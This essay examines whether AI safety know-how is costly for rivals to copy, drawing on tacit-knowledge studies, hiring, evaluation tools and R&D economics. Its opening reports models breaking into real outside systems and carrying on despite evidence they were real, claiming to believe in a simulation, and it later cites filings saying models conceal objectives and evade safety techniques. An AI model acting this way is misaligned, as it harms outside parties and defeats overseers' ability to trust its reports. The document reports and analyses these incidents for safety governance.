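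The longest delay was in discovering the January incident, which went unnoticed in Anthropic's records for about seven months. The first search missed it. To check for others, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. A developer that hears about such a fault still has to search its own records, which its rivals cannot do for it, and needs tools that can process them.

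The first public explanation was also incomplete. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. In September, it said it should not have relied so heavily on Claude's stated beliefs. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown each piece of evidence on its own, judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such evidence in about 1 percent of its actions. A competitor that relied on the July post would have secured its test environments but had little reason to examine its model.

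Constantin, writing after the September assessment, still presents the incident mainly as a supplier problem. A supplier problem explains how the models reached the internet, but not why Mythos 5 carried on there despite the evidence.

Outsiders may be better placed than any one developer to spot patterns across these cases. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents and is helping to assess what OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face. Anthropic agreed to give METR access to transcripts and to let employees share confidential information with METR's investigators, who can ask about judgments that nobody wrote down.

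## Experienced staff and internal tools

METR's investigators can ask about judgments that nobody wrote down, but a rival usually can't, so it has to hire the people who make those judgments or learn to make them itself. Sociologists have studied how hard this is by following laboratories that tried to repeat one another's work.

### A laser that nobody built from papers

In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins followed the spread of the TEA laser, a high-pressure gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory announced in 1970. It made a good test case because a copy either worked or didn't. Collins recalled in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) that a working beam could make the laboratory wall smoke. The equipment was also cheap, and anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

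In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built or were building a TEA laser. He interviewed people at each, and later at the North American laboratories where the technique originated. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or had exchanged staff with it. Four of the 12 transfers he mapped involved someone moving between laboratories for a long period.

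Some lasers failed because the wire between a large capacitor and the top electrode was too long. The circuit diagram showed the connection but not how short it had to be, so someone working from the diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, too far from the electrode. Visitors to a laboratory with a working laser would have seen the metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode, and would have built one too.

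Visits also often failed, because the builders did not fully understand their own lasers. One laboratory gave others equations for the shape of the electrodes and the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which one recipient found impossible. Another British laboratory filed the shapes roughly from templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that cooperation could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

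Scientists could have put some of the missing knowledge into words. But the British universities were competing with one another, and some scientists answered visitors' questions without volunteering anything more. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always proved you had done the work but never enabled anyone else to do it. We therefore can't tell from the study how many laboratories failed because the skill was hard to describe and how many failed because someone withheld information.

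*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* points out that some builders copied the short wire without knowing that its length mattered. If nobody knew, it is odd to call it knowledge at all. This philosophical objection makes little difference to a rival, which needs the short wire whatever we call it. But such ignorance does limit what a company can pass on, because nobody can explain a step they don't know they are taking.

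*The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* (Cowan, David and Foray, 2000) also questions how economists use the idea of tacit knowledge. One reason for scepticism is that some skills are unwritten only because writing them down is tedious. A later article on the TEA laser gave scale drawings, instructions for making a special tool and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory planning to work from it still telephoned its authors first, and after the call decided to make the electrodes from a different material.

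Collins (2001) later studied a case in which the two sides were trying to help each other. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* describes how physicists at Moscow State University measured the quality factor of sapphire, which reflects how long a crystal rings after being struck. They had reported values of up to 400 million for about 20 years, while nobody in the West had got above about 50 million.

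In 1998 a Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and one of the Russians then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high reading. The Russian left a crystal behind, and the Glasgow group tried 20 ways of suspending it before he checked his notebooks and found that it was not as good as he had said. He returned in June 1999 with another crystal, and after a week's work the group measured more than 100 million. One of its members later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present. The skill took about a year to transfer even with willing teachers, though the poor crystal caused part of the delay.

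### Copying the atomic bomb

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) used the historical record and weapons designers' recollections to argue that tacit knowledge is crucial to designing nuclear weapons. They argued that if design stopped and nobody trained a new generation of designers, building the weapons again would partly require reinventing them.

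As part of their evidence, Mackenzie and Spinardi recount in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in June 1945. Soviet designers set out simply to copy it, with Stalin's full support, and took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several of its scientists had worked on the first bomb.

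By the measure Mansfield used for industrial products, the Soviet Union took longer to copy the atomic bomb than the United States took to develop it. But Mackenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that the Soviets spent much of that time producing plutonium in a country devastated by war. They also accept that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device fairly quickly.

A comparison within one country removes some of these complications. When the United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952, its designers had all the written knowledge of the first laboratory, Los Alamos. Their first two tests failed, and one explosion was too weak to knock down the device's tower. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Michael Dennis blames this partly on missing skill, but adds that Livermore was trying new materials and designs. A team that had stuck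 to the Los Alamos designs might have done better.

Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a weapons programme, but will make it fail more often at first, cost more and take longer. Competitors in AI safety don't need plutonium or a test site, so a lack of tacit knowledge seems unlikely to hinder them more than that.

The weapons laboratories also had software that captured much of what they knew. American design programs had up to a million lines of code, and the laboratories checked them against real explosions. The designers whom Mackenzie and Spinardi interviewed insisted that the programs still needed human judgment. The United States then had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers, and Dennis reports that training one took about ten years. As these designers retired, their skill could disappear without any other country gaining it. An AI company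 that breaks up an experienced safety team could lose know-how in the same way.

### Judgment in AI safety work

Collins distinguishes five kinds of knowledge that people can pick up by working together but not from a paper. The AI safety examples in this table are invented, but each resembles work that safety teams do.

| Kind of knowledge | Why a reader doesn't get it | Possible example in AI safety |
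|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The holder keeps it back, or the journal has no room for it | The attacks that led a company to tighten a threshold |
| Mismatched salience | The reader doesn't know what to ask, and the holder doesn't think to mention it | Restarting a training run when one particular measure drifts |
| Ostensive | People can point to it but struggle to describe it | The place in a transcript where a model begins to suspect a test |
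| Unrecognised | The holder doesn't realise that it matters | An old filter that happens to remove misleading training examples |
| Uncognised | People do it without knowing how | A feeling that a test of honesty is really measuring obedience |

People can write down some of this judgment as a method. Anthropic's check on Claude Mythos 5, which showed the evidence to separate copies of the model, is now public. Another developer can run it without having learnt from experience to distrust a model's stated beliefs, but would still have to recognise when the check is needed.

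A competent engineer could also set a threshold by following the procedure Anthropic published. A rival would still have to decide how many chemistry students it is willing to turn away to stop one more attack, but it can make that decision itself and might reasonably choose differently from Anthropic.

Choosing which research to do may depend more on experience. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy on what doctoral students call "taste". Karpathy writes that when a student suggests a problem, the adviser's face shows within a split second whether it is worth pursuing. The adviser has weighed the problem's importance, difficulty and history without listing them, and the student gradually learns to do the same.

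If experienced safety researchers share such a sense, they should tend to prefer the same projects. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this by asking researchers to score proposals for AI safety experiments that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Four researchers scored each group of proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The team measured agreement by comparing the two pairs' preferences.

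Before discussion, the researchers agreed only 53 percent of the time, which is close to a coin toss. Agreement rose to 68 percent for strong preferences that they had revised after discussion. The team then kept 92 comparisons in which the scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale, and estimated agreement on those at 77 percent.

These results make research taste look less like a settled skill that one company could own. Some of the early disagreement arose because people misread a proposal, and some because they differed over whether a technique would work. Discussion increased agreement, as Collins would expect, although the 15-point rise also reflects the removal of less confident answers. Baig and colleagues measured agreement and did not carry out the proposals, so we don't know whether the ones researchers preferred would have produced better safety methods. A company's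 best researchers could still have excellent judgment that their peers don't share.

### How skill leaves a company

The obvious way to get someone's judgment is to hire them. In the 1930s Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley published many papers on the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, but other laboratories often couldn't build one without someone who had worked on Lawrence's. Dennis writes that when the physicist Merle Tuve wanted a cyclotron in Washington, he brought in a Berkeley graduate to be sure of success.

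AI companies can hire experienced safety staff from their competitors. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all headquartered in California, where most non-compete agreements are void, so an employee can generally leave for a direct competitor. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, joined Anthropic in May 2024 to continue working on the same kind of problem.

Companies can still sue over trade secrets. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI accused a former engineer of copying confidential files before taking a job at OpenAI, and the next month it sued OpenAI. Those suits concerned commercial AI development rather than safety. Trade-secret law is also better at protecting files than judgment. A court can order a former employee to return a dataset, but the law generally lets employees take their ordinary professional skill with them, including the ability to tell a good evaluation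 from a bad one.

However, a new employee does not bring everything needed to reproduce earlier work. The Russian physicist was an expert on his own apparatus, but he still did not get a high reading in his first week in Glasgow. A safety researcher who changes companies leaves behind the old training data, the monitoring software and the colleagues who knew the rest of the system. Hiring is probably a better way to transfer a general sense of what works than to transfer a particular safeguard.

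Know-how also spreads when friends at different companies talk. A former OpenAI employee, speaking anonymously, said that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally". If so, companies in the same city gain more than developers in other countries. Collins's research on laser builders suggests that competition can stop this informal sharing. When he told one laboratory about useful progress at another, the first did not try to contact the second. The most advanced British laboratory helped the others, apparently because it was far enough ahead to have little to fear from them.

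Skill is harder to steal than documents. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* reports that Soviet agents obtained about 10,000 pages of technical material from the American bomb project, but its author doubts that research taste would be easy to steal. A spy agency could instead try to bring skilled people to its own country. The Soviet Union brought some of its spies home, but made limited use of them because it did not fully trust them.

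### What companies leave unpublished

Some safety know-how stays inside a company only because nobody has published it. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that much of the company's safety work was unpublished. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and to require researchers to convince several colleagues before publishing. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had grown wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad. The restrictions covered AI research in general, so they don't show how many safety papers the company delayed.

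Other accounts come from unnamed employees who spoke to one outside researcher, and deserve less weight. A former OpenAI policy researcher said that approval for papers had become harder to get over the previous few years, especially for those that described a problem without offering a solution. Another former employee said that the Superalignment team, which OpenAI has since disbanded, had mostly been free to publish. In late 2023 a senior Anthropic researcher said that the company's policy was to publish safety research even at a commercial cost, although some of it was never published. A second Anthropic researcher gave much the same account in 2025, and added that teams weigh a result's usefulness against the effort of writing it up.

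These accounts establish that all three companies have unpublished safety work, but give little evidence of its value. Much of it may be small improvements that nobody had time to describe. Reading about even those would help a rival avoid repeating failed experiments. But this part of a company's lead comes from secrecy rather than skill, and a six-month embargo gives at most a six-month advantage over anyone able to use the paper.

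### Tools that replace skill

People can also build a skill into a machine. In the early years of PCR, a method for copying DNA, each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" who could make the reaction work. Today laboratories buy a PCR machine and learn to use it. Collins lists such ready-made methods among the ways a difficult technique becomes routine.

Safety teams now have some free tools of this kind. The UK's AI Security Institute released Inspect in 2024. The software gives a model a set of tasks, lets it use tools in an isolated environment, scores the results and keeps a log. Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, automates more of the work. One model makes up a situation and talks to the model under test, playing both the user and any software the tested model calls. Another model then scores the conversation for behaviour such as deception.

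A rival that adopts both saves a lot of engineering, but it must still write test situations that resemble how people use its own product. It also has to check the automatic scores against conversations that experienced people have read, because a scoring model can miss subtle deception or flag it where there is none. Someone must then decide which results are bad enough to delay a release, and make sure the test environment is cut off from the internet.

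Sharing tools also carries a risk, because a fault in a shared tool can affect everyone who uses it. Irregular's misconfigured exercises affected four developers within a few months. A developer that had built its own exercises might have made a different mistake or no mistake at all.

The hardest tools to replace are probably those that connect to a company's own systems. Like Anthropic, a rival could write a program to search its transcripts for break-ins, perhaps with an AI model's help, but it would need to have kept comparable records in a searchable form. Monitoring software also has to work with a company's servers, privacy rules and procedures for banning users. If a company published its code, a competitor would save some work but would still have to build most of these connections.

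### When models run the experiments

AI systems may reduce the value of inherited skill by doing the research themselves. Google DeepMind's automated search for probe designs was a narrow example. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured a model's broader ability to design experiments and learn from the results.

The eight tasks come from AI research in general, such as choosing training data and fine-tuning models. Only one of the listed areas, making models resist adversarial prompts, is close to safety. The model being tested describes each experiment in words, and a separate AI agent writes and runs the code. This agent is the same in every run, so the model's own coding skill doesn't affect its result. Each attempt gets 40 hours on a single Nvidia H100 GPU.

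Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, who worked with the same coding agent and the same limits. They compared each model with the best human attempt on each task:

compute multiplier = GPU hours the expert needs ÷ GPU hours the model needs

Both figures are times to reach the same score. If the expert takes 40 hours and the model takes 20, the multiplier is 2.

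GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost an average of $282 each, compared with $9,123 for the experts, including their pay. The multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months before December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. The quality of their final results has doubled about every 14.6 months over the whole period.

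A company that can buy expert-level experimental design for a few hundred dollars has less need to hire someone who learnt it at a competitor. How far this applies to safety depends partly on how easy the results are to score. All eight tasks have a quick, reliable score, but safety researchers often have to work out what to measure. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks, and the comparison experts had been able to see their scores.

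Models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. In safety work, failing to repeat tests could lead a developer to adopt a new classifier because it let through one attack instead of three, a difference that may be due to chance.

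None of the 540 model submissions the team classified contained a component that was not already in the literature. Most of the better ones combined known methods. The human submissions contained no such components either, so originality did not give the experts an advantage, at least on these tasks.

People kept a clearer lead over models in judging safety proposals. On the 92 comparisons that Baig and colleagues collected, Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers' preferences 60 percent of the time, against an estimated 77 percent for other researchers. Fable 5's agreement rose to 69 percent when the two proposals addressed different questions. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did little better than chance. The margin of error for each model is about ten points, and newer models have come out since the results appeared in August 2026. A company may be able to automate many of its safety experiments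 before it can trust a model to choose which ones are worth running.

As models take over more of this work, access to the best ones matters more. If the three-month doubling continued and held for safety research, a developer whose best model was six months behind would need four times as much computing power to get the same result. Renting a competitor's model closes much of that gap, but only after the competitor releases it.

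Rented models also refuse some requests. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 both refused one of the eight TasteVal tasks, and a safety team that asks a rented model to write attacks could also be refused. The team might then need a capable model without refusal training, like the one that wrote the training data for Anthropic's classifiers.

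## Whether hard-to-copy safety pays the company that builds it

A developer with its own attack records, labelled examples and experienced safety staff has something that rivals would need time and money to rebuild. It earns nothing from this unless somebody pays for safety. The optimistic argument has four premises:

1. Safety know-how is costly to copy, so rivals can't match it for some time.
2. Customers, insurers or regulators reward safer developers.
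3. They can tell which developers are safer.
4. The reward covers the cost of the research, and much of it would disappear if rivals caught up.

If all four are true, safety research pays for itself, and the common worry that each company will wait for others to do it is at least exaggerated.

The first premise is partly true. Google quickly adopted Anthropic's probe design but had to build most of the rest itself, so the inventor of a safeguard gets a head start of uncertain length. The other premises are about money, and there is less evidence for them.

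### What business buyers reward

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Fortune that the company had found "synergies" between its safety work and building models that appeal to businesses. "Businesses value trust and reliability," he said. This may well be true, but his statement is weak evidence because Anthropic markets itself partly on safety.

Buyers mostly talk about things other than safety. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic's Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* draws on a survey of 820 decision makers in the first half of 2026, in which the leading measures of success with AI were productivity (55 percent) and cost reduction (51 percent). The analysts also believe that buyers are paying more attention to reliability and security. However, buyers' measures of success are a poor guide to what would make them rule out a supplier. Airlines, for example, would reject an unsafe aircraft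 even though few would list safety among the benefits of a new one.

Anthropic's sales don't clearly show whether safety attracts customers. Anthropic, the developer most closely associated with safety, took in $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026, about 14 times as much as a year earlier. But growth slowed to 45 percent in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames mainly on the quality of its models relative to those of OpenAI and others. Lost trust could also have played a part, because Anthropic disclosed in that quarter that Claude models had broken into outside systems. However, OpenAI disclosed similar incidents in the same months and seems to have done better, which suggests that customers were mostly choosing models for their capability.

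None of this evidence shows how much anyone pays for safety alone. Buyers probably pay for some kinds of safety and not others, depending on who gets hurt.

| Protection | Who suffers if it fails | Can a buyer notice the difference? |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer refusals of innocent requests | The buyer | Yes, in ordinary use |
| Resistance to instructions hidden in web pages or documents | The buyer, whose data an attacker may steal | Partly, by testing |
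| Keeping an agent from attacking outside systems | Outsiders, and the buyer if they sue | Usually only after an incident |
| Blocking help with weapons | Outsiders | Hardly |

A bank that uses Claude to answer customers' letters has good reason to pay for the protection in the second row. It gains almost nothing from the protection in the last row, because its staff would not ask about nerve agents anyway. It does benefit if the classifiers that block such questions become cheaper to run and interrupt its work less often, as Anthropic's did. The market therefore rewards a developer more reliably for making a weapons classifier cheaper and less disruptive than for making it harder to break.

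Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, put a number on this conflict between safety and what sells. In their model, each developer divides its computing power between performance and safety. The odds that it avoids causing a disaster are

*s* = *A* × *X*ᵅ × *p*⁻ᶿ

Here *X* is the computing power used for safety, *p* is the performance of the system, and *A* and *α* describe how productive safety work is. The exponent *θ* measures what researchers call the safety tax. If *θ* is 1, a developer that doubles its system's performance without using more computing power for safety halves the odds of avoiding disaster. If *θ* is 0, better performance does not reduce safety. *θ* can also be negative, when buyers consider only safe systems to perform well. Jensen and colleagues give self-driving cars as an example.

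A developer's chance of winning the race in this model is its share of total performance:

*q*₁ = *p*₁ / (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + …)

Safety does not appear in the formula. A developer spends on safety only because it would lose the prize and more in a disaster. The optimistic argument holds only in a market where safety also helps a company win. Judging by the table, AI seems to have such a market for some protections but not for others.

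### Safety in Anthropic's prospectus

Before a company first sells shares to the public in the United States, it must disclose its risks to investors. Anthropic did so on 26 October 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counted about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300. According to those pages, safety costs money, but a lack of it could cost much more.

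The direct drawback for the company is delay. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic put off training a new base model while it strengthened its defences against theft of the model's weights. The company warns that safety measures may slow its progress relative to competitors and affect revenue growth. The delay is an imperfect test of whether Anthropic would accept commercial losses for public safety, because a stolen model would also hurt its business.

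A company's safety positions can also provoke political opposition. Anthropic refused to let the US government use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic warns that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases, buy nothing or demand extra contractual protections. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company also fears its public positions could lead to investigations, selective enforcement of rules and worse treatment in government contracts.

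That dispute counts against the second premise, since the government, a very large customer and also a regulator, punished Anthropic for a policy that Anthropic regards as part of safety. But the dispute has little to do with know-how. Anthropic lost the government's business over which uses it would allow, and a better classifier would not have won it back.

The case for safety as an asset rests mostly on the losses it prevents. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Potential AI Harms and Business Costs* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects a harmful event could lead to lawsuits, regulatory action, reputational damage and lost customers. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* gives a similar list, adds higher security costs and slower deployments, and calls safety central to Anthropic's brand. Amodei has argued that companies can succeed commercially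 while competing on safety.

Mowshowitz reads the October filing as playing down how much Anthropic would give up for safety. On that reading, the company will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow its development only if the whole industry does. The delay over weight security fits this reading a little less well, because Anthropic took it alone. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Such a company might fund a safeguard at a loss, so its spending wouldn't prove that safety is profitable.

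A prospectus is a poor guide to how likely each risk is, because lawyers include almost every conceivable risk in case shareholders sue over a missing one. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that Anthropic says little in the prospectus about the risks to people other than investors. A prospectus is meant to tell investors what an accident would cost the company, but most of the damage from a very large accident would fall on people who own no shares in it.

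For moderate risks, insurers could give the company a financial reason to prevent that damage by charging careful developers less. Anthropic warns that a single insurer may not have enough capacity for the largest risks, and that "the insurance industry in the aggregate" might not either. An insurer that can't cover a loss has no reason to offer a discount for making it less likely.

Regulators could reward safety know-how more directly. If a government allowed only models with a tested weapons classifier on the market, a developer that already had one could keep selling while its rivals built theirs. The harder the know-how was to copy, the longer that advantage would last. Since most risk management in AI remains voluntary, few developers can count on such an advantage today.

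### Telling safe developers apart

Suppose one developer has a 0.03 percent chance each year of causing a catastrophe and another has a 0.02 percent chance. The first would cause one about every 3,300 years and the second about every 5,000. The difference matters a great deal if a catastrophe would kill millions of people, but customers could not detect it from the two companies' records.

Buyers have to judge safety by indirect signs, which are poor. The leading companies measure resistance to hidden instructions in incompatible ways. Anthropic's paid attackers found too few serious weaknesses to show clearly that its newest classifier system is harder to break than the older design. A buyer such as a bank can't tell how much safer the system has become if the developer itself can't be sure.

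The problem may get worse as models improve. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. The company says it may become less able to measure how well aligned its models are as a result.

Even after an accident, customers may not be able to tell careful companies from careless ones. A customer whose chatbot fails to solve a problem can try another and see that it works. But if a chatbot helps someone attack a water supply, customers may become wary of all chatbots, because nobody can easily show that the others would have refused. Careful developers then lose business along with the careless one. A careful developer in that position gains little by keeping its safety methods to itself, but it is also unlikely to recover the money it spent on them.

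Safety know-how that is hard to copy is easier to advertise than know-how that is merely secret. A company that relies on secrecy has to give away some of its advantage to prove that it exists, which is Arrow's difficulty with selling information. If the advantage is hard to rebuild, the company can publish the design, invite people to attack the system and report the results, and rivals will still have most of the work ahead of them. Anthropic's classifier papers may serve as this kind of advertising, whatever the company's reasons for publishing them. But it only works on readers who can judge the results, and most business buyers probably can't.

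### Two models of research that leaks

Economists have studied what happens to private research when rivals get part of it for free. In *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (1988), d'Aspremont and Jacquemin imagine two identical companies selling the same product. Each chooses how much research to do to lower its production costs, and then how much to produce. A fraction *β* of each company's results leaks to the other, so the first company's cost per unit is

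*c*₁ = *A* − *x*₁ − *β* *x*₂

Here *A* is the cost before any research, and *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the cost reductions from each company's own research. *β* ranges from 0, where nothing leaks, to 1, where everything does.

The rival's research affects the first company in two ways. It makes the rival a stronger competitor, which hurts, and it lowers the first company's own costs, which helps. In this market, a dollar off a company's own cost raises its output by twice as much as a dollar off the rival's cost reduces it. For each dollar that the rival's research takes off the rival's cost, the net effect on the first company is therefore proportional to

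2*β* − 1

The rival's research hurts if less than half of it leaks and helps if more than half does.

We can use invented numbers to work out how much research the companies would do. Suppose the price starts at $20 and falls by $1 for each unit sold, each unit costs $10 to make before any research, and reducing that cost by *x* dollars requires *x*² dollars of research. The table compares companies that each choose their own amount of research with companies that choose the amounts jointly to maximise their combined profit but still compete when they sell the product.

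| Share that leaks | Own research, chosen separately | Total fall in each company's cost | Own research, chosen jointly | Total fall in each company's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.86 | 2.86 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Half | 2.22 | 3.33 | 2.22 | 3.33 |
| All | 1.43 | 2.86 | 4.00 | 8.00 |

Leaks discourage research. When two companies act separately and everything leaks, each company's own research cuts its costs by half as much as it would if nothing leaked. But each also receives the other's results, so its costs fall just as far as they would without leaks, and it spends a quarter as much on research. Making know-how harder to copy can therefore raise every company's research budget without improving any of their products.

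In the right-hand columns, joint research nearly triples each company's effort when everything leaks and cuts it by more than half when nothing does. Companies whose research doesn't leak use it mainly to take customers from each other, and in a joint project they would agree to do less of that. If safety know-how is hard to copy and wins customers, a joint project that doesn't lead the companies to share more of what they know could reduce total safety research.

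The model fits AI safety best where research makes a safeguard cheaper to run, as with Anthropic's cascade. It also assumes that the two companies' results add up, but two red teams might find the same weakness and have nothing to teach each other. The model counts only the gains and losses of producers and customers, and d'Aspremont and Jacquemin find that the companies do less research than would be best even for those two groups together.

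In their model, leaked results arrive by themselves. Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, argue that a company can use outside knowledge only if it does research of its own, a capability later known as absorptive capacity. In simplified form, a company's new knowledge is

*z* = *M* + *γ* × *θ* × *R*

where *M* is its own research, *R* is its rivals' research, *θ* is the share that leaks (this *θ* has nothing to do with the safety tax) and *γ* is the share of the leak that the company can absorb. The important assumption is that *γ* grows with *M*.

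Suppose rivals do 100 units of safety research and half of it leaks. A developer with no safety researchers might absorb a tenth of the leak, or 5 units. If it does 20 units of research itself, it might absorb 60 percent of the leak, or 30 units, for a total of 50. Its own research therefore adds 45 units to what it knows, compared with 20 if nothing had leaked.

Leaks therefore reduce what a company keeps of its own discoveries, but they also increase what it gains from having people who understand other companies' discoveries. Cohen and Levinthal conclude that spillovers need not discourage research, and they found some support for this in American manufacturing, using Levin and colleagues' survey of R&D managers. Leaks should increase the gain from having such people more where outside knowledge is hard to absorb. That seems to describe AI safety fairly well, judging by Google's work on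 probes.

This gives followers a reason to employ safety researchers, but only if someone else is publishing and human expertise remains the bottleneck. A developer that can use an AI model to read the papers and run the experiments may need a much smaller team to absorb rivals' results.

### A worked example

Consider a company deciding whether to spend $100 million on a safety project. All the numbers are invented. The project would reduce the chance that the company's model causes a $10 trillion catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points, or one in 10,000. The expected benefit to society is

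$10 trillion ÷ 10,000 = $1 billion

so the project is worth ten times its cost. The company has $500 billion to lose, which is everything it is worth. Its own expected benefit is

$500 billion ÷ 10,000 = $50 million

On that basis alone, the company would not go ahead. Now suppose that customers value the method, so it brings in $80 million of extra profit if no rival has it and $30 million if rivals copy it quickly.

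| Millions of dollars | Method stays exclusive | Rivals copy it |
|---|---|---|
| Company's share of the avoided catastrophe | 50 | 50 |
| Extra profit from customers | 80 | 30 |
| Cost of the project | −100 | −100 |
| **Result** | **+30** | **−20** |
| Result if customers pay nothing | −50 | −50 |

Exclusivity changes the decision here only because customers care about the method. If they don't, the company loses $50 million whether or not anyone can copy the method. A weapons classifier may be closer to the last row of the table than to the row above it.

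To break even, the company needs the method to itself for only 40 percent of the method's useful life, if the customer profit builds up evenly over that time. A probe that the company must refit for every new model has a short life, so the time rivals need to copy the whole procedure for building probes matters more than the time they need to copy a single probe.

The required customer benefit is also small relative to the largest developers' revenue. An extra $80 million would be about half a percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. No survey of buyers could detect an effect that small, so the weak evidence on what buyers pay for doesn't rule it out.

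A larger company also has more to lose in a catastrophe. In October 2026 the finance professor Aswath Damodaran valued Anthropic at $1.475 trillion, according to EconoTimes. For a company worth that much, its share of the avoided catastrophe would be worth $147.5 million, and it would fund the project even if no customer cared about it. A start-up worth $10 billion would gain $1 million and would have no reason to consider the project. A developer could therefore still build easily copied know-how if it is large enough to want it for its own protection.

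Delaying a release could easily outweigh all of this. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter averaged about $180 million a day. If the project delayed a new model by ten days and the company lost a tenth of its revenue on each of those days, the delay would cost another $180 million, nearly twice the project's budget. A safeguard that doesn't delay a release is therefore a much better investment than an equally good one that does, regardless of stickiness or customer demand.

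### When a rival's accident hurts everyone

So far copying has only taken customers away. But a rival's accident could also damage the company, for example if governments reacted by suspending every similar model. Suppose such an accident would cost the company $300 billion, and that a rival who copies the method reduces the chance of one by the same one in 10,000. Copying then brings the company

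$300 billion ÷ 10,000 = $30 million

and its total gain when rivals copy rises from $80 million to $110 million. It now goes ahead either way.

The company would still prefer not to be copied, since exclusivity brings in $130 million. It would prefer to be copied only if this prevented enough expected damage to make up for the $50 million of lost customer profit. The accidents that copying makes less likely would have to cost the company more than $500 billion in total for that to happen. A single rival's accident can't cost that much, because $500 billion is all the company has. But if two rivals could each have an accident that cost it $300 billion, copying would be worth $60 million. A company with several dangerous competitors may therefore do best by giving its method away.

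A rival's accident could also benefit the company, if customers responded by moving to the safest supplier. Copying would then take away that prospect too. An expected gain of $200 billion from a rival's accident would make copying $20 million more costly to the company. Customers probably do switch after small failures they can blame on one company, such as a data leak, but a catastrophe might not leave much of a market to win.

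A model of the race to artificial general intelligence by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn gives a bleaker view of shared losses. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that in the model, a catastrophe hurts every company, whoever caused it, so a company that drops out faces the same danger but loses its chance of winning. Companies may therefore keep racing even when they expect the race as a whole to do more harm than good. Each company also puts a larger share of its resources into speed as the number of competitors grows.

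Shared losses thus give a company a reason to help its rivals become safer, but not much reason to slow down itself. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that one solution is for a company to commit credibly to moving more cautiously, since its competitors should then slow down too. Private know-how does little to slow competitors, because they respond to caution they can see. The model may also help explain why companies that would not slow down alone support rules for the whole industry.

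### Harm that falls outside the market

Two things reduce what a company earns from safety research, and hard-to-copy know-how addresses only the first. Imitators take some of the customer profit, which is the $50 million difference between the two columns in the worked example. The company can keep that money if its method is hard to copy. The second is that people outside the company benefit from $950 million of avoided harm without paying for it, whether or not a rival copies the method.

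Making the company liable for the harm would do little to close this second gap. A court could order it to pay the full $10 trillion, but a company worth $500 billion would go bankrupt after paying a twentieth of that, so its expected benefit from the project would stay at $50 million.

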